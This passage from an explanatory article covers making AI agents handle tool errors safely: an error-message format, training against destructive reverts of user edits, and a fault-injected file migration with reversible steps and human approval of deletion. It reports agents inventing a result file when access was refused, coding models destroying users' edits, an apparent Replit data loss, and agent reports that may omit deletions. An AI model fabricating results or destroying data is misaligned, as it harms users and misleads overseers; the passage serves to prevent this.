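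Woo and colleagues built the second format into software that runs language models. On the explicit errors in ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu, Ma and colleagues, success rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The software identified errors from their wording and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of them. A version that was given the type of every injected fault raised success by a further 16.8 and 18.5 points for the two groups, so including the error type in a tool's error messages would probably help further. On Kraishan's tasks, the format made no measurable difference.

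They also tested a coding agent, with two different models, on six small projects in which a data service refused access. In the normal format, the agent with the larger model invented a result file in half of its runs. With the new format, both versions reported the problem in all 12 runs, contacted the service once and wrote no file. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the change takes little effort to try.

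The advice to retry is dangerous for tools that change something, such as one that makes payments. Woo and colleagues therefore want the harness to limit this advice to calls that only read data, idempotent calls (those that have the same effect whether made once or twice), and calls to systems that reject duplicates. Before retrying any other call, the agent should find out what the earlier one did.

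### Training agents not to destroy data

A developer can also train a model to leave unexpected changes in its environment alone. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, reports that the company's coding models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to reinforcement learning who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and it rewarded the model for not reverting them.

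Training an agent to respect a user's edits lets it practice from an unexpected state, where it recovers by leaving the edits alone. This addresses one cause of destructive actions, but the same agent may still respond badly to an empty query result, as the Replit agent apparently did. Engineers can train for other surprises in the same way, for example by making a file disappear, a table appear empty or another agent change the settings. The reward should depend on comparing the data before and after the run, because an agent's own report may leave out what it deleted.

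Training makes destructive actions less likely, but the harness can prevent them whatever the model has learned, for example by denying the agent permission to delete the live database.

### A file migration that fails halfway

Suppose an agent has to move 10,000 customer files to a new server. It copies each file, updates the file's address in a database, and deletes the originals at the end. After about 5,000 files, the connection drops. Some files are on both servers, one may be incomplete, and the last address update may not have gone through.

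A script could do most of this work, so the agent matters mainly for the cases that the script can't handle. Engineers can inject these faults and train the corresponding repairs, using checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) to compare copies:

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| The connection drops during a copy | Check the last file, copy it again if necessary, and continue from there |
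| The confirmation of an address update gets lost | Read the record before writing to it again |
| A copy reports success but is incomplete | Compare checksums and copy the file again |
| The list of files leaves out half of them | Compare the list with a count made before the start |
| The old server refuses access to a folder | Leave the folder alone and report it |
| A colleague edits a file after the agent has copied it | Copy the edited version and keep the colleague's change |

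Training runs should start from saved states, such as after 10%, 50% and 90% of the files, and just before the deletion. The model being trained should produce many of these states itself, and a stronger model can grade its next steps. About a fifth of the runs could be free of faults, as in PALADIN. A program should check the final state of both servers and the database, and a run that loses a file should get no reward, even if the agent's report is honest. One fault, such as the incomplete list, should be kept out of training so that the test includes an unfamiliar one.

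Most steps are easy to make reversible. Copying leaves the original in place, and a log of the old addresses lets the harness undo every database update. Until the originals are deleted, the worst mistake means repeating some copying, so u is small. Deleting them raises u to the value of the files. The harness can instead lock the originals in an archive for 30 days, and it can refuse to archive any file whose copy has a different checksum. It can safely retry reads and copies automatically, but it needs to check an address update before retrying it.

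Before letting the agent do the copying unsupervised, engineers could require it to pass the 299-trial test for a 99% success rate on each of the six faults, or 1,794 trials in all. A safe stop can count as a pass, but the report should count stops separately. The agent should also do no worse than before on migrations without a fault.

If 1 migration in 20 runs into trouble and the agent mishandles 1% of those, 1 migration in 2,000 needs a person to repair it. That rate is tolerable while the originals exist, but it might not be for permanent deletion. Showing that the agent loses files in fewer than 1 in 10,000 faulty migrations would take about 30,000 trials without a loss, and those trials would cover only the faults in the table. Having a person approve the final deletion once per migration, after a separate program has compared every checksum, is much less work.
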